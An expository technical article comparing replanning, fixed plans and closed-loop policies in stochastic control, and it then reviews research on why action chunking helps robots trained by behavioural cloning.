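Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues designed a problem in which replanning loses two thirds of the available reward. The Reactivity Maze, a later variant, has six locations in a ring, and the agent has to be at location 0, the goal, after its last action. It starts at the goal, but any action it takes there sends it to one of the other five locations at random.

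A knob determines how much control the agent has at those five locations. At its initial setting of 5, the agent can stay where it is or move exactly as many places around the ring as it chooses. At a lower setting $k$, its chosen move works with probability $k/5$, and otherwise the agent lands on the goal. At 0, every move leads to the goal. Turning the knob by one setting uses an action and moves the agent to a random location other than the goal.

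The agent receives a reward of 1 for finishing at the goal with the knob at 5, 0.33 for finishing there with the knob lower, and 0 for finishing anywhere else. The problem has seven time steps and therefore six decisions.

Under the best policy, the agent never turns the knob. It leaves the goal, stays wherever it lands until the last decision, and then jumps back for a guaranteed reward of 1. Value belief propagation, which takes later reactions into account, found this policy. SOGBOFA, which approximates marginal MAP, replanned at every step but used its first five actions to turn the knob down to 0, then moved to the goal and earned 0.33.

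SOGBOFA chose this because a fixed plan has to specify the last move before the agent knows where it will land. If the agent leaves the goal and then stays put, any given last move is right for only one of the five possible locations, so the plan earns 0.2. More complex sequences that leave the knob at 5 can earn up to about 0.328, still less than the guaranteed 0.33. An exact marginal MAP planner would therefore also turn the knob down.

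One ordinary move would have been enough to change the plan, because the agent would then have known its location and, with the knob still at 5, could have found a fixed plan with a certain reward of 1. Turning the knob down instead puts the agent in a known location with less control, and turning it back up would send the agent somewhere unpredictable again, so the planner keeps turning it down at each step. After the third turn, there isn't enough time left to restore the knob to 5 and reach the goal.

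This result is consistent with the guarantee, because the first plan was also worth 0.33. A perfect MAP planner does even worse, with an average reward of about 0.13.

### Certainty equivalence in linear systems

A replanning agent uses only the first action of each plan, so it behaves optimally if that action is always the best policy's action too. This is the case for linear systems with quadratic costs and independent noise. Take the machine whose distance from its target follows $x_{t+1} = a x_t + u_t + w_t$, and suppose the lowest expected cost from the next step onwards is $p\,x_{t+1}^2$ plus a constant. Averaging over the disturbance gives

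$$\mathbb{E}\left[p\,(a x_t + u_t + w_t)^2\right] = p\,(a x_t + u_t)^2 + p\,\text{Var}(w_t)$$

The noise adds $p\,\text{Var}(w_t)$ whatever the correction $u_t$ is, so the best correction is the same as it would be without noise. Adding the cost of the current step and choosing the best $u_t$ gives another quadratic plus a constant, so the argument also works for the previous step.

This result is called the certainty-equivalence principle. An agent with only noisy measurements of the state can use its average estimate of $x_t$ instead of the true value. This is still optimal if the noise is Gaussian and the agent's actions don't affect the quality of the measurements. *Performance Gaps Between Open-Loop, Certainty-Equivalent, and Optimal Control Under Action-Dependent Observations* shows that in this standard setting the saving over the best fixed plan grows at least in proportion to $T$.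 A nominal planner that replans at every step gets all of this saving, even though it ignores the noise when planning.

### Why small disturbances do little harm

Most real systems aren't linear, but nominal replanning can still come very close to the best policy. *Fourth-order suboptimality of nominal model predictive control in the presence of uncertainty* (Messerer, Baumgärtner and colleagues, 2024) proves that for smooth problems without constraints, the extra cost of nominal replanning is of order $\sigma^4$, where $\sigma$ is the typical size of the disturbances. When the disturbances are small enough, halving them therefore divides the extra cost by about sixteen.

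The fourth power comes from two facts. The disturbances average to zero, so their effects proportional to $\sigma$ cancel, and the best action differs from the nominal one only by an amount of order $\sigma^2$. A smooth cost is also nearly flat around its minimum, so an error of $\delta$ in the action raises the cost by about $\delta^2$. With $\delta$ of order $\sigma^2$, the increase in cost is of order $(\sigma^2)^2 = \sigma^4$.

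A one-step example shows both effects. An agent aims at a point $u$ and lands at $u + \sigma$ or $u - \sigma$ with equal probability. The cost of landing at $y$ is $e^y - y$, which is lowest at $y = 0$ and rises faster above 0 than below it. A nominal planner aims at 0, but the agent should aim slightly lower.

| $\sigma$ | Best aim | Cost of aiming at 0 | Lowest possible cost | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
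| 0.1 | −0.005 | 1.005004 | 1.004992 | 0.000012 |
| 0.2 | −0.020 | 1.020067 | 1.019868 | 0.00020 |
| 0.4 | −0.078 | 1.081072 | 1.077953 | 0.0031 |

With $\sigma = 0.2$, the noise itself raises the cost by about 0.02, a hundred times as much as the agent loses by ignoring it.

Over several steps, the nominal planner also misjudges future costs. Messerer and colleagues work backwards through the steps and show that the expected costs of nominal replanning and the best policy agree up to terms of order $\sigma^3$ at every step. Their proof assumes a shrinking horizon, a unique best action in every state, and a cost that curves upwards around that action. They credit Wendell Fleming with a similar continuous-time result from 1971.

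Mohamed, Chakravorty and colleagues (2020), in *On the Feedback Law in Stochastic Optimal Nonlinear Control*, reach the same rate by expanding the expected cost in powers of the noise level $\sigma$. The noise-free term depends only on the nominal actions, and the $\sigma^2$ term depends only on those actions and the policy's linear response to small deviations. Both terms are the same for the optimal policy and nominal replanning, so their costs can differ only at order $\sigma^4$ and above.

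Mohamed and colleagues go further and argue that nominal replanning is the best that engineers can do in practice. In a test on a one-dimensional system, replanning did at least as well as a numerical solution of the full stochastic problem, which sometimes performed erratically. An exact solution could not have done worse than replanning, so the test is evidence of how much numerical errors matter, not of a flaw in the optimal policy.

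Constraints can make the loss much larger. Suppose the agent should now land as low as possible without going below 0, and its cost is $y$ plus a penalty of 10 for each unit below 0. The nominal planner aims at 0, so the agent lands at $-\sigma$ half the time, and its expected cost is $5\sigma$. If it aimed at $\sigma$, it would never go below 0 and its expected cost would be $\sigma$. The loss is therefore $4\sigma$. Halving the disturbances only halves this loss, because the cost has a sharp corner at 0 and so isn't nearly flat around the nominal action.

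Messerer and colleagues tested a less extreme version with ten decisions. The system tends to drift away from its target of 0, and the agent pays a penalty if the state falls below −0.1. They smoothed the corner of the penalty slightly, so their theorem still applies when disturbances are very small. The loss followed the fourth-power rule until $\sigma$ reached about 0.1, where the rule broke down for starting points further from the target. At that size, a single disturbance is large enough to push the system from its target to −0.1. They conclude that planners that account for uncertainty are likely to do much better than nominal ones only when disturbances are large or constraints matter.

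The fourth-power result doesn't apply to the problem with the knob either. Being sent to one of five random locations is not a small deviation from a predicted path, and the right move is different in each location.

### Acting in order to learn

Replanning can also fail if the agent doesn't know what effect its actions have. Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976), in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, study an agent that has to keep a number $x$ close to 0 for two steps. It starts at 0 and changes according to

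$$x_{t+1} = 0.7\,x_t + b\,u_t + 3.5 + \text{noise}$$

The agent chooses $u_t$ without knowing $b$, but observes $x$ exactly. After each step, it is penalized for the square of $x$ and, with a smaller weight, for the square of the action.

In the hardest of the seven cases, $b$ has an average of 0 and is equally likely to be positive or negative. A nominal planner sets $b$ to 0, so actions have no effect in its model and it chooses $u_0 = 0$. A planner that finds the best fixed plan also chooses 0, because an action that is equally likely to push $x$ either way only makes $x$ more variable. With $u_0 = 0$, $b$ has no effect on $x_1$, so the agent learns nothing about $b$ and chooses 0 again when it replans. Its average cost is 24.10.

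The best policy starts with $u_0 = 1.67$. This makes $x_1$ less predictable, but $x_1$ now contains information about $b$, which the agent can use to choose a second action that counteracts the constant push of 3.5. The average cost falls to 17.60.

An action that affects both the state and what the agent will know has a dual effect, a term Bar-Shalom and Tse take from Feldbaum. Dual control takes both effects into account. An action chosen partly to gain information is called a probe. Bar-Shalom and Tse call a method "closed-loop" only if it anticipates future observations, and "feedback" if it only reacts to past ones, so replanning is feedback control in their terms.

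In the other six cases, the agent has some idea in advance whether $b$ is positive or negative, so it has a reason to act, and acting reveals more about $b$. An agent that repeatedly computed the best fixed plan came within 0.5% of the lowest possible cost in five of these cases and within 5% in the sixth. Bar-Shalom and Tse think the short horizon may be one reason it did so well.

Nominal replanning did much worse in some of these cases because it wasn't cautious enough. A large action multiplied by an uncertain $b$ has a very uncertain effect, so the agent should take smaller actions than it would if it knew $b$. In one case, the nominal planner's first action was 5.30, while the best first action was 2.46. The average cost was 17.18 for nominal replanning, 12.53 for replanning the best fixed plan, and 12.50 for the best policy. A planner that accounts for uncertainty when choosing a fixed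 plan can therefore be cautious, but it has no reason to choose actions in order to learn $b$.

Bar-Shalom and Tse's own method adds an estimate of the value of future information. It reduced the cost in the hardest case to 18.70, but it did worse than repeatedly computing the best fixed plan in the other six cases. The estimate is approximate, and probing is wasteful if the agent would learn enough without it.

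### When measurements depend on actions

*Performance Gaps* examines how the cost of not probing grows with the horizon. The October 2026 analysis uses a linear system with a quadratic cost, but the strength of each measurement depends on the action:

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + w_t, \qquad y_t = C u_t x_t + z_t$$

Here $|A| < 1$, so the system is stable, and $w_t$ and $z_t$ are random noise. If the action is 0, the measurement $y_t$ is pure noise.

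A certainty-equivalent agent chooses $u_t = K \hat{x}_t$, where $\hat{x}_t$ is its estimate of the state and $K$ is the best multiple for an agent that sees the state. $K$ changes slightly near the end of the run. When the estimate is close to 0, the action is too, so the agent learns almost nothing even if the true state is far from 0. If the estimate starts at exactly 0, the agent never acts and does no better than the best fixed plan.

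Whether this happens from other starting points depends on a number $q$, which measures how much the agent learns from its ordinary actions:

$$q = \frac{A^2 K^2 C^2 \bar{\Sigma}^2}{\sigma_z^2}$$

$\bar{\Sigma}$ is the variance of the state when the agent has no useful measurements, and $\sigma_z^2$ is the variance of the measurement noise. When the estimate is small and the agent's uncertainty is close to $\bar{\Sigma}$, the expected square of the next estimate is about $(D^2 + q)\,\hat{x}_t^2$, with $D = A + BK$. The agent's corrections shrink the estimate by a factor of $D$, while new information moves it away from 0. If $D^2 + q$ is below 1, the estimate and the actions shrink toward 0, and the measurements become less useful.

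The table shows how much two policies save compared with the best fixed plan. The ranges are for an example with $A = 0.9$, $B = 1$ and equal weights on the squared state and squared action.

| Range of $q$ | Saving of the best policy | Saving of certainty equivalence |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.055 | Stays below a constant | Stays below a constant |
| 0.12 to 0.87 | Grows at least in proportion to $T$ | Stays below a constant |
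| Above 3.43 | Grows at least in proportion to $T$ | Grows at least in proportion to $T$, unless the estimate starts at 0 |

In the middle range, the loss from using certainty equivalence instead of the best policy therefore grows at least in proportion to $T$. The standard problem has no such loss, because certainty equivalence is optimal there.

Nobody knows how to compute the best policy for this system in general, so the proof uses a simpler one. The agent normally follows certainty equivalence, but it adds a fixed amount to its action as a probe when its estimate is close to 0, its uncertainty is high and it hasn't probed recently. The probe adds cost, but it produces a useful measurement and can move the estimate away from 0, which makes the next few actions informative too. For $q$ above 0.12 in the example, the expected benefit exceeds the added cost. The agent can repeat the probe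 throughout the run, so the total reduction in cost grows with $T$.

The theorems don't determine how the best policy's saving grows in the interval from 0.055 to 0.12, or how the saving from certainty equivalence grows in the interval from 0.87 to 3.43. In simulations, certainty equivalence began to gain an advantage only near the upper end of the second interval. All these results are for systems with one state variable and one control.

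### Planning with feedback rules

A planner can also include its own later reactions in its predictions. To find the best policy in their ten-step test, Messerer and colleagues used a tree with a separate action for every possible history of disturbances. Even with only two possible values for each disturbance, the tree needed 1,023 actions, and each extra step would roughly double that number.

A cheaper method is to search for simple feedback rules. For a linear system, the planned action at step $k$ can be

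$$u_k = v_k + \sum_{i=1}^{k} \Phi_{k,i}\, w_{i-1}$$

The number $v_k$ is the action the agent takes if there are no disturbances, and each $\Phi_{k,i}$ determines how strongly the agent reacts to one earlier disturbance. The agent can calculate past disturbances by comparing each observed state with the one it predicted. If all the $\Phi_{k,i}$ are 0, the rule is a fixed plan.

Writing the rule in terms of disturbances makes it easier to optimise. If each action were a multiple of the current state, the predictions would contain products of the multiples from different steps, and a search could stop at a solution that is only locally best. With the formula above, every predicted state and action is linear in the unknown numbers. For quadratic costs and suitable constraints, the problem is therefore convex, so any locally best solution is also the best overall.

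Feedback rules are especially useful when there are constraints, because predictions based on a fixed plan overstate how far the system may stray. For the unstable machine with $a = 1.2$, the predicted standard deviation after six steps is 4.2 under a fixed plan but only 1 if the plan cancels each error as it appears. With Gaussian disturbances, a planner would have to aim 7.0 units above a limit to have a 95% chance of staying above it under the fixed plan, but only 1.6 units above it with the corrections.

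In *Stochastic MPC with Online-optimized Policies and Closed-loop Guarantees*, Bartos, Didier and colleagues (2025) re-optimise such rules at every step. Their method guarantees that the planning problem always has a solution and that the system meets each constraint with the required probability. These guarantees are hard to get with Gaussian disturbances, because these can be arbitrarily large.

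They tested the method on a simulated building. The controller had to minimise heating costs while keeping a room above 21°C with at least 70% probability at every step. It planned six steps ahead in runs of ten steps, with 5,000 random sequences of disturbances. The costs in the table are relative to holding the room at 21.5°C, so a more negative number is better.

| Method | Average cost | Lowest chance of being above 21°C at any step | Average time to plan |
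|---|---|---|---|
| New method | −18.86 | 69.4% | 12.9 ms |
| New method with a looser end condition | −19.65 | 69.7% | 21.7 ms |
| Earlier method with feedback rules | −18.72 | 91.2% | 2.0 ms |
| First set of rules, never revised | −18.85 | 69.6% | – |

The earlier method kept the room warmer than necessary, which made it slightly more expensive. All four methods plan with feedback rules, so the test doesn't measure how much these rules improve on fixed sequences.

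Replanning barely changed the cost with the standard form of the new method, because the first set of rules already specified how the controller should react to disturbances. Bartos and colleagues also point out that the standard end condition keeps later plans close to the first one. With the looser end condition, replanning lowered the cost.

The number of unknowns grows with the square of the planning horizon. This is much slower than the growth of a tree, but computing each plan still takes more computation than computing a fixed sequence. The method also assumes the controller can measure the state exactly, so it never needs to probe. Bartos and colleagues leave noisy or incomplete measurements for future work.

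## Committing to several actions at a time

An agent can also observe the state only once every few steps. An action chunk is a run of $h$ actions that the agent chooses together and carries out without using new observations. It then observes the state and chooses the next chunk. With $h = 1$, the agent follows an ordinary closed-loop policy, and with $h = T$, it follows a fixed plan.

The error of the machine that has to stay on target starts at 0 and follows $x_{t+1} = a\,x_t + u_t + w_t$. At the start of each chunk, the agent sees the error and cancels the part that would carry over. New disturbances then build up until the next observation. The table shows the lowest possible expected cost over 20 steps.

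| Chunk length | $a = 0.5$ | $a = 1$ | $a = 1.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 22.5 | 30 | 34.4 |
| 5 | 24.9 | 60 | 109 |
| 10 | 25.8 | 110 | 510 |
| 20 | 26.2 | 210 | 10,879 |

With $a = 1.2$, the cost of a fixed plan grows exponentially with the length of the run. With chunks of a fixed length, it grows only linearly, because each new chunk cancels the error left by the last one.

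Halving the chunk length never makes the best possible policy worse. An agent that observes every five steps can ignore every second observation and act like one that observes every ten. Likewise, observing at every step is at least as good as using any longer chunk. Yet robots trained on human demonstrations often do better when they take several actions between observations. This is possible because a trained policy is not the best possible one, so the effect of chunk length on a trained robot's success rate needs a separate explanation from its effect on the best policy's value.

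### Why robot learning adopted chunks

In behavioural cloning, engineers train a neural network to predict a human demonstrator's actions from the robot's camera images at the time. Two systems from 2023, ACT and Diffusion Policy, made it common to predict a whole sequence of actions and execute part of it before using new images. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, report that leading systems now act without new images for as long as half a second to a second.

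One reason to commit to several actions at a time is that choosing them can take longer than the interval between actions. *DREAM-Chunk* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a network that took 129 milliseconds to choose actions for an arm that needed a new one every 33 milliseconds. But executing more actions without new observations also helps in simulators that pause while the network computes, so speed can't be the only reason.

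The drawback is slower reactions. In one of Zeng and colleagues' tasks, a robot has to tip a bottle until exactly one pill falls out. If the pill falls early in a chunk of actions, the robot keeps tipping.

### How much the best chunked policy can lose

Li, Park and Levine (2025), in *Decoupled Q-Chunking*, bound the loss by considering an agent that replays chunks of $h$ actions from many recorded runs of the best closed-loop policy. From a given state, the agent draws each chunk with the same frequency as it followed that state in the recorded runs, then carries it out without observing the states in between.

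The difference is measured by the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The recorded runs are weakly open-loop consistent with error $\varepsilon_h$ if this distance is at most $\varepsilon_h$ throughout the chunk from every recorded starting state. The comparison covers each state together with the action taken there, except at the end of the chunk, where it covers only the state.

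In the earlier example, action C leads to X or Y with equal probability, and the agent has to go left from X and right from Y. Replaying the best policy's actions sends the agent left half the time, whether it is in X or Y. A quarter of the replays go right from X and another quarter go left from Y. Neither happens in the recorded runs, so the distance is 0.5. If every action had only one possible outcome, the distance would be 0.

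With rewards between 0 and 1 and discount factor $\gamma$, the best closed-loop policy is worth at most this much more than the best chunked policy:

$$\frac{\gamma\, \varepsilon_h}{(1-\gamma)\left(1 - (1-\varepsilon_h)\,\gamma^h\right)}$$

Li and colleagues also prove that the bound is tight. For any chunk length above 1 and any $\varepsilon_h$ up to 0.5, some problem has exactly this gap.

We can recover the formula by supposing that each chunk goes wrong with probability $\varepsilon_h$ and that the agent then loses every reward from the next step on, a total of $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. Otherwise it reaches the next chunk in the same position as before. The gap $D$ then satisfies

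$$D = \varepsilon_h\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} + (1-\varepsilon_h)\,\gamma^h D$$

and solving for $D$ gives the bound.

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and chunks of ten actions, the largest possible total reward is 100. The worst-case gap is about 1.0 if $\varepsilon_h$ is 0.001, 9.5 if 0.01, and 53 if 0.1. Even a small inconsistency can cause a large loss because the agent takes the same risk in every chunk. In many problems the loss is much smaller because the agent can correct a mistake at the next observation.

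For a fixed $\varepsilon_h$, longer chunks reduce the bound because the agent starts fewer of them. But $\varepsilon_h$ stays the same or rises as chunks get longer. If doubling the chunk length from 10 to 20 also doubled $\varepsilon_h$ from 0.01 to 0.02, the bound would rise from 9.5 to 10.0.

### Mistaking a lucky outcome for a reliable one

Many learning methods estimate the value of an action partly from their own estimate of the next state's value, so errors pass backwards from step to step. Estimating the value of ten-action chunks makes this chain of estimates ten times shorter. However, if an agent learns from recorded runs, the recorded actions may have depended on observations that it won't have when it runs a chunk blindly.

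Suppose an agent first goes either up or down. Going down gives a certain reward of 0.9. Going up leads to room A with probability 0.01 and otherwise to room B. After going up, the only reward is 1, for pressing a red button in room A. The recorded agent goes up first in half its runs, then presses the red button in A and a black one in B.

Every recorded run of "up, red" earned 1, because the agent pressed red only when it was in A. A chunked value estimate therefore gives "up, red" a value of 1 and ranks it above going down. But if the agent goes up and then presses red without checking where it is, it earns 0.01 on average.

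Weak consistency doesn't rule this out. From the start, $\varepsilon_h$ is only about 0.01, since a replay would draw "up, red" as rarely as it occurs in the data. But a learner that maximizes value picks "up, red" every time. Li and colleagues prove that the resulting loss can come close to half the largest possible total, however small $\varepsilon_h$ is.

Strong consistency requires each recorded chunk, taken separately, to lead to nearly the same states when an agent replays it blindly. "Up, red" fails because the recorded runs always went through A, and the replays would do so only 1% of the time. In the numerical example, the learned policy loses at most about 27 out of 100 if the data and the best policy's runs are both strongly consistent with error 0.01 and the data include the best policy's chunks. The corresponding limit for the best chunked policy is 9.5.

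### When to run only the first action

As in model predictive control, an agent can run only the first action of a chunk and then choose again. In the example with X and Y, the best policy's recorded runs make "C, left" look certain to succeed. An agent that runs the whole chunk succeeds half the time, but one that runs only C can always succeed because it sees where it landed before choosing its next action.

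This doesn't help the agent that wants to press the red button. Once it has gone up, it can no longer get the 0.9.

The difference lies in how much the recorded results vary after the first action. All the best policy's runs that start with C succeed, while those that start with up occasionally earn 1 and otherwise earn nothing. Li and colleagues prove that running only the first action is nearly optimal if outcomes vary little both after a given first action within each data source and after a given whole chunk across all sources. The sources must include runs of the best policy. Even then, running the whole chunk can be much worse.

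Strong consistency alone gives a weaker guarantee for running only the first action. The bound grows by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 in the numerical example, so it exceeds the largest possible total.

Li and colleagues' method estimates values for long chunks of actions but trains the policy to output shorter ones. It outperformed every method they compared it with on the six hardest environments in OGBench, a benchmark for learning long tasks from recorded data.

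### Feedback within a block

Lu and colleagues compare two agents that plan in blocks of $K$ steps and receive the same forecasts, if any, at the start of each block. One fixes all $K$ actions at that point. The other also observes the state before every action. Let $V^{\text{open}}$ and $V^{\text{fb}}$ be the best values the two can achieve. Let $g_V(s)$ be the extra reward that feedback brings in a single block starting from state $s$, if $V$ gives the value of the state at the end of the block. Their October 2026 theorem is

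$$0 \;\leq\; g_{V^{\text{open}}}(s) \;\leq\; V^{\text{fb}}(s) - V^{\text{open}}(s) \;\leq\; \frac{\max_{s'} g_{V^{\text{fb}}}(s')}{1-\gamma^K}$$

The lower bound comes from an agent that uses feedback in the first block and none afterwards. The upper bound comes from assuming that the largest gain from one block is available again in every later block.

In the matching problem with four equally likely states, an agent that sees the state only at the start of each block matches it on the first step and then guesses. With blocks of ten steps and $\gamma = 0.99$, seeing the state at every step would add 6.4 to the return from each block. This gain recurs in every block, so the total gap is $6.4/(1 - 0.99^{10}) \approx 67$, which equals the upper bound. If the task ended after one block, the gap would equal the lower bound.

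Feedback also makes planning easier. With feedback, an agent that knows the value of each state at the end of the block can plan the block quickly by dynamic programming, but choosing the best blind sequence for the block is NP-complete, as it is for a complete plan.

### Why blind execution can help a trained robot

A policy trained on demonstrations makes small mistakes, which take the robot into situations that the demonstrations don't cover. The policy then makes larger mistakes. Reacting more often can make this worse if the reactions are wrong.

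Suppose a machine's error halves at each step on its own. A badly trained policy responds to an error of $x$ by adding $0.7x$ in the same direction. It also predicts that this removes the error, so it plans no further corrections in the chunk. If it chooses one action at a time, the error grows by a factor of 1.2 per step and is about 6.2 times as large after ten steps. With chunks of five, the error grows by the same factor in the first step of each chunk, then halves in each of the other four. After ten steps it is less than 1% of its original size.

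*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* proves that if the system is stable without feedback, sufficiently long chunks of actions keep the robot's total deviation within a constant multiple of its prediction error on the demonstrations, however long the run. The required chunk length grows only with the logarithm of constants that describe the system and how sharply the policy reacts. The robot has to execute the chunk, since predicting many actions and using only the first gives no such protection. Executing chunks without feedback wouldn't protect the robot if the system magnified its own errors.

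Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, tested whether the robot needs to commit to several actions. They had it choose a new action at every step, but from an observation several steps old. They also tried choosing the delay at random. The table shows success rates in simulation, with the best chunk length and delay for each set of tasks.

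| Tasks | Current observation | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 (90 tasks) | 68.9% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 93.6% |
| Robomimic Square | 69.0% | 85.4% | 80.8% | 82.4% |
| Robomimic Tool Hang | 28.0% | 75.2% | 51.6% | 71.8% |

On Libero-90, old observations explain the whole benefit. They may help because the robot had accumulated less error when it made them. Lazzati and colleagues prove that in smooth, deterministic systems, errors can grow as $2^H$ over $H$ steps if the policy uses the current state. With chunks of length $k$ or a delay of $k$, the growth is at most of order $(k+1)^{H/k}$. For 20 steps and $k = 5$, that is 1,296 instead of about a million, up to constant factors.

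A fixed delay isn't enough on Tool Hang, where the robot must assemble a frame and hang a tool on it. Lazzati and colleagues suggest that a chunk also works like an ensemble, a group of predictors whose errors partly cancel out, because its actions use observations of different ages. Random delays recover most of the benefit, which supports this explanation. But averaging the predictions, the usual way to combine an ensemble, reached only 42.2%, so the comparison to an ensemble doesn't fully explain the result.

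### Demonstrators who remember

People often pause before they grasp or pull something. In one Libero task, the demonstrator stops for several steps at a drawer handle before opening the drawer. The camera image barely changes during the pause, so a network can't predict from the current image alone whether the pause should continue. A chunk of actions can include both the pause and the pull.

Zeng and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the demonstrator. Their networks took the last two camera frames as input and predicted 15 actions. The robot ran between 1 and 15 of these before the network predicted again from new frames. With human demonstrations, an intermediate number worked best on all four simulated tasks. With demonstrations from programs that used only information also available to the network, running one action at a time worked best.

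They then added hidden pauses and repeated alignment movements to the program's behaviour on a task where the robot attaches a table leg. Executing more actions between observations became useful again. Robots that looked too often tended to repeat the alignment without ever inserting the leg.

Compounding errors mattered less in their tests. Running four actions at a time was best with only 100 demonstrations from the original program, but the advantage of longer execution disappeared with 200 or more. Adding demonstrations in which the programs corrected the robot's failures also changed the best number of actions very little.

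However, Lazzati and colleagues found little correlation across the Libero tasks between how much the demonstrator's actions seemed to depend on the past and how much chunks helped. Libero provides only 50 demonstrations per task, so compounding errors may have mattered more there.

If missing history is the problem, a network that sees more history should have less need to run several actions without new observations. On the table-leg task, with 200 human demonstrations, increasing the input from 2 frames to 16 or 20 lowered the best number of actions to run at once from 6 to 1 or 2. With 1,000 demonstrations from the modified program, networks with long histories succeeded 93.2% of the time while running fewer than four actions at once. The best result with two frames was 90.6%, with six actions at once.

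Zeng and colleagues repeated the comparison on two real tasks, dispensing one pill and sliding a slip of paper into a small bag.

| Task | Frames seen | 2 actions at a time | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pill | 2 | 50% | 60% | 75% |
| Pill | 8 | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| Pill | 12 | 75% | 70% | 60% |
| Paper | 2 | 60% | 40% | 80% |
| Paper | 8 | 85% | 70% | 55% |
| Paper | 12 | 75% | 65% | 65% |

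Each figure comes from only 20 attempts, so the difference between 75% and 90% is three successes. The reversal is more convincing because it appears in both tasks. Committing to eight actions at a time worked best with two frames, while committing to two actions worked best with eight frames. Twelve frames did worse than eight at the shortest length, probably because longer inputs need more training data.

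### What happens to an error during a chunk

The stability theorem assumes that errors eventually fade without feedback. Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, tested this by adding a small error to one action in twelve simulated manipulation tasks. The errors were about as large as the policies' usual prediction errors. Goyal compared the disturbed run with an undisturbed one, either replaying the remaining actions without feedback or letting the policy choose again at every step.

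A starting state counted as stable if the difference between the runs shrank at a rate that would at least halve it over the period measured, and as unstable if it grew at a rate that would at least double it. Either trend also had to be statistically clear. Over 24 blind steps, at most 5.5% of states were stable in any set of runs, and between 3% and 31% were unstable. Over the first eight steps, between 40% and 85% were unstable, so most of the growth came early and then the difference levelled off.

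The theorem's definition of stability lets an error grow at first by a constant factor, but requires it to fade later. Early growth alone therefore doesn't contradict the theorem, but the error rarely faded clearly over 24 steps.

Replanning often stopped an error from growing, but it almost never made the error clearly shrink. Goyal suggests that cloned policies are trained on too few examples of recovery to learn how to correct themselves. The test used one error at a time and didn't measure task success, so it can't show which chunk length is best.

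### Correcting a chunk while it runs

DREAM-Chunk lets a robot react within a chunk without running its main network again. The network proposes several chunks, and a much smaller model predicts the situation each chunk should produce at each step. The robot compares these predictions with what it observes and takes its next action from the chunk whose prediction matches best. Its actions therefore depend on new observations, but it can choose only among actions already proposed.

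Chen and colleagues tested the method on a robot that had to put a can into a box that a person was moving. With five proposals, the success rate rose from 10% to 65%. On three tasks with a cheaper arm and ten proposals, it rose from 75% to 95%, from 60% to 80%, and from 35% to 45%, with 20 attempts per result.

The extra proposals take time to compute. In the can task, generating five took 635 milliseconds, compared with 195 for a single chunk, and the robot visibly paused. Generating 10 to 20 proposals on a remote computer lowered the success rate to between 30% and 40%, probably because of the longer delays.

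The proposals also have to contain useful corrections. In simulations with random errors in the robot's actions, extra proposals helped more when the demonstrators had learned to cope with such errors. On the real robots, the proposals were mostly small variations on the same movement, which could adjust an imprecise grasp but rarely included a different way to do the task.
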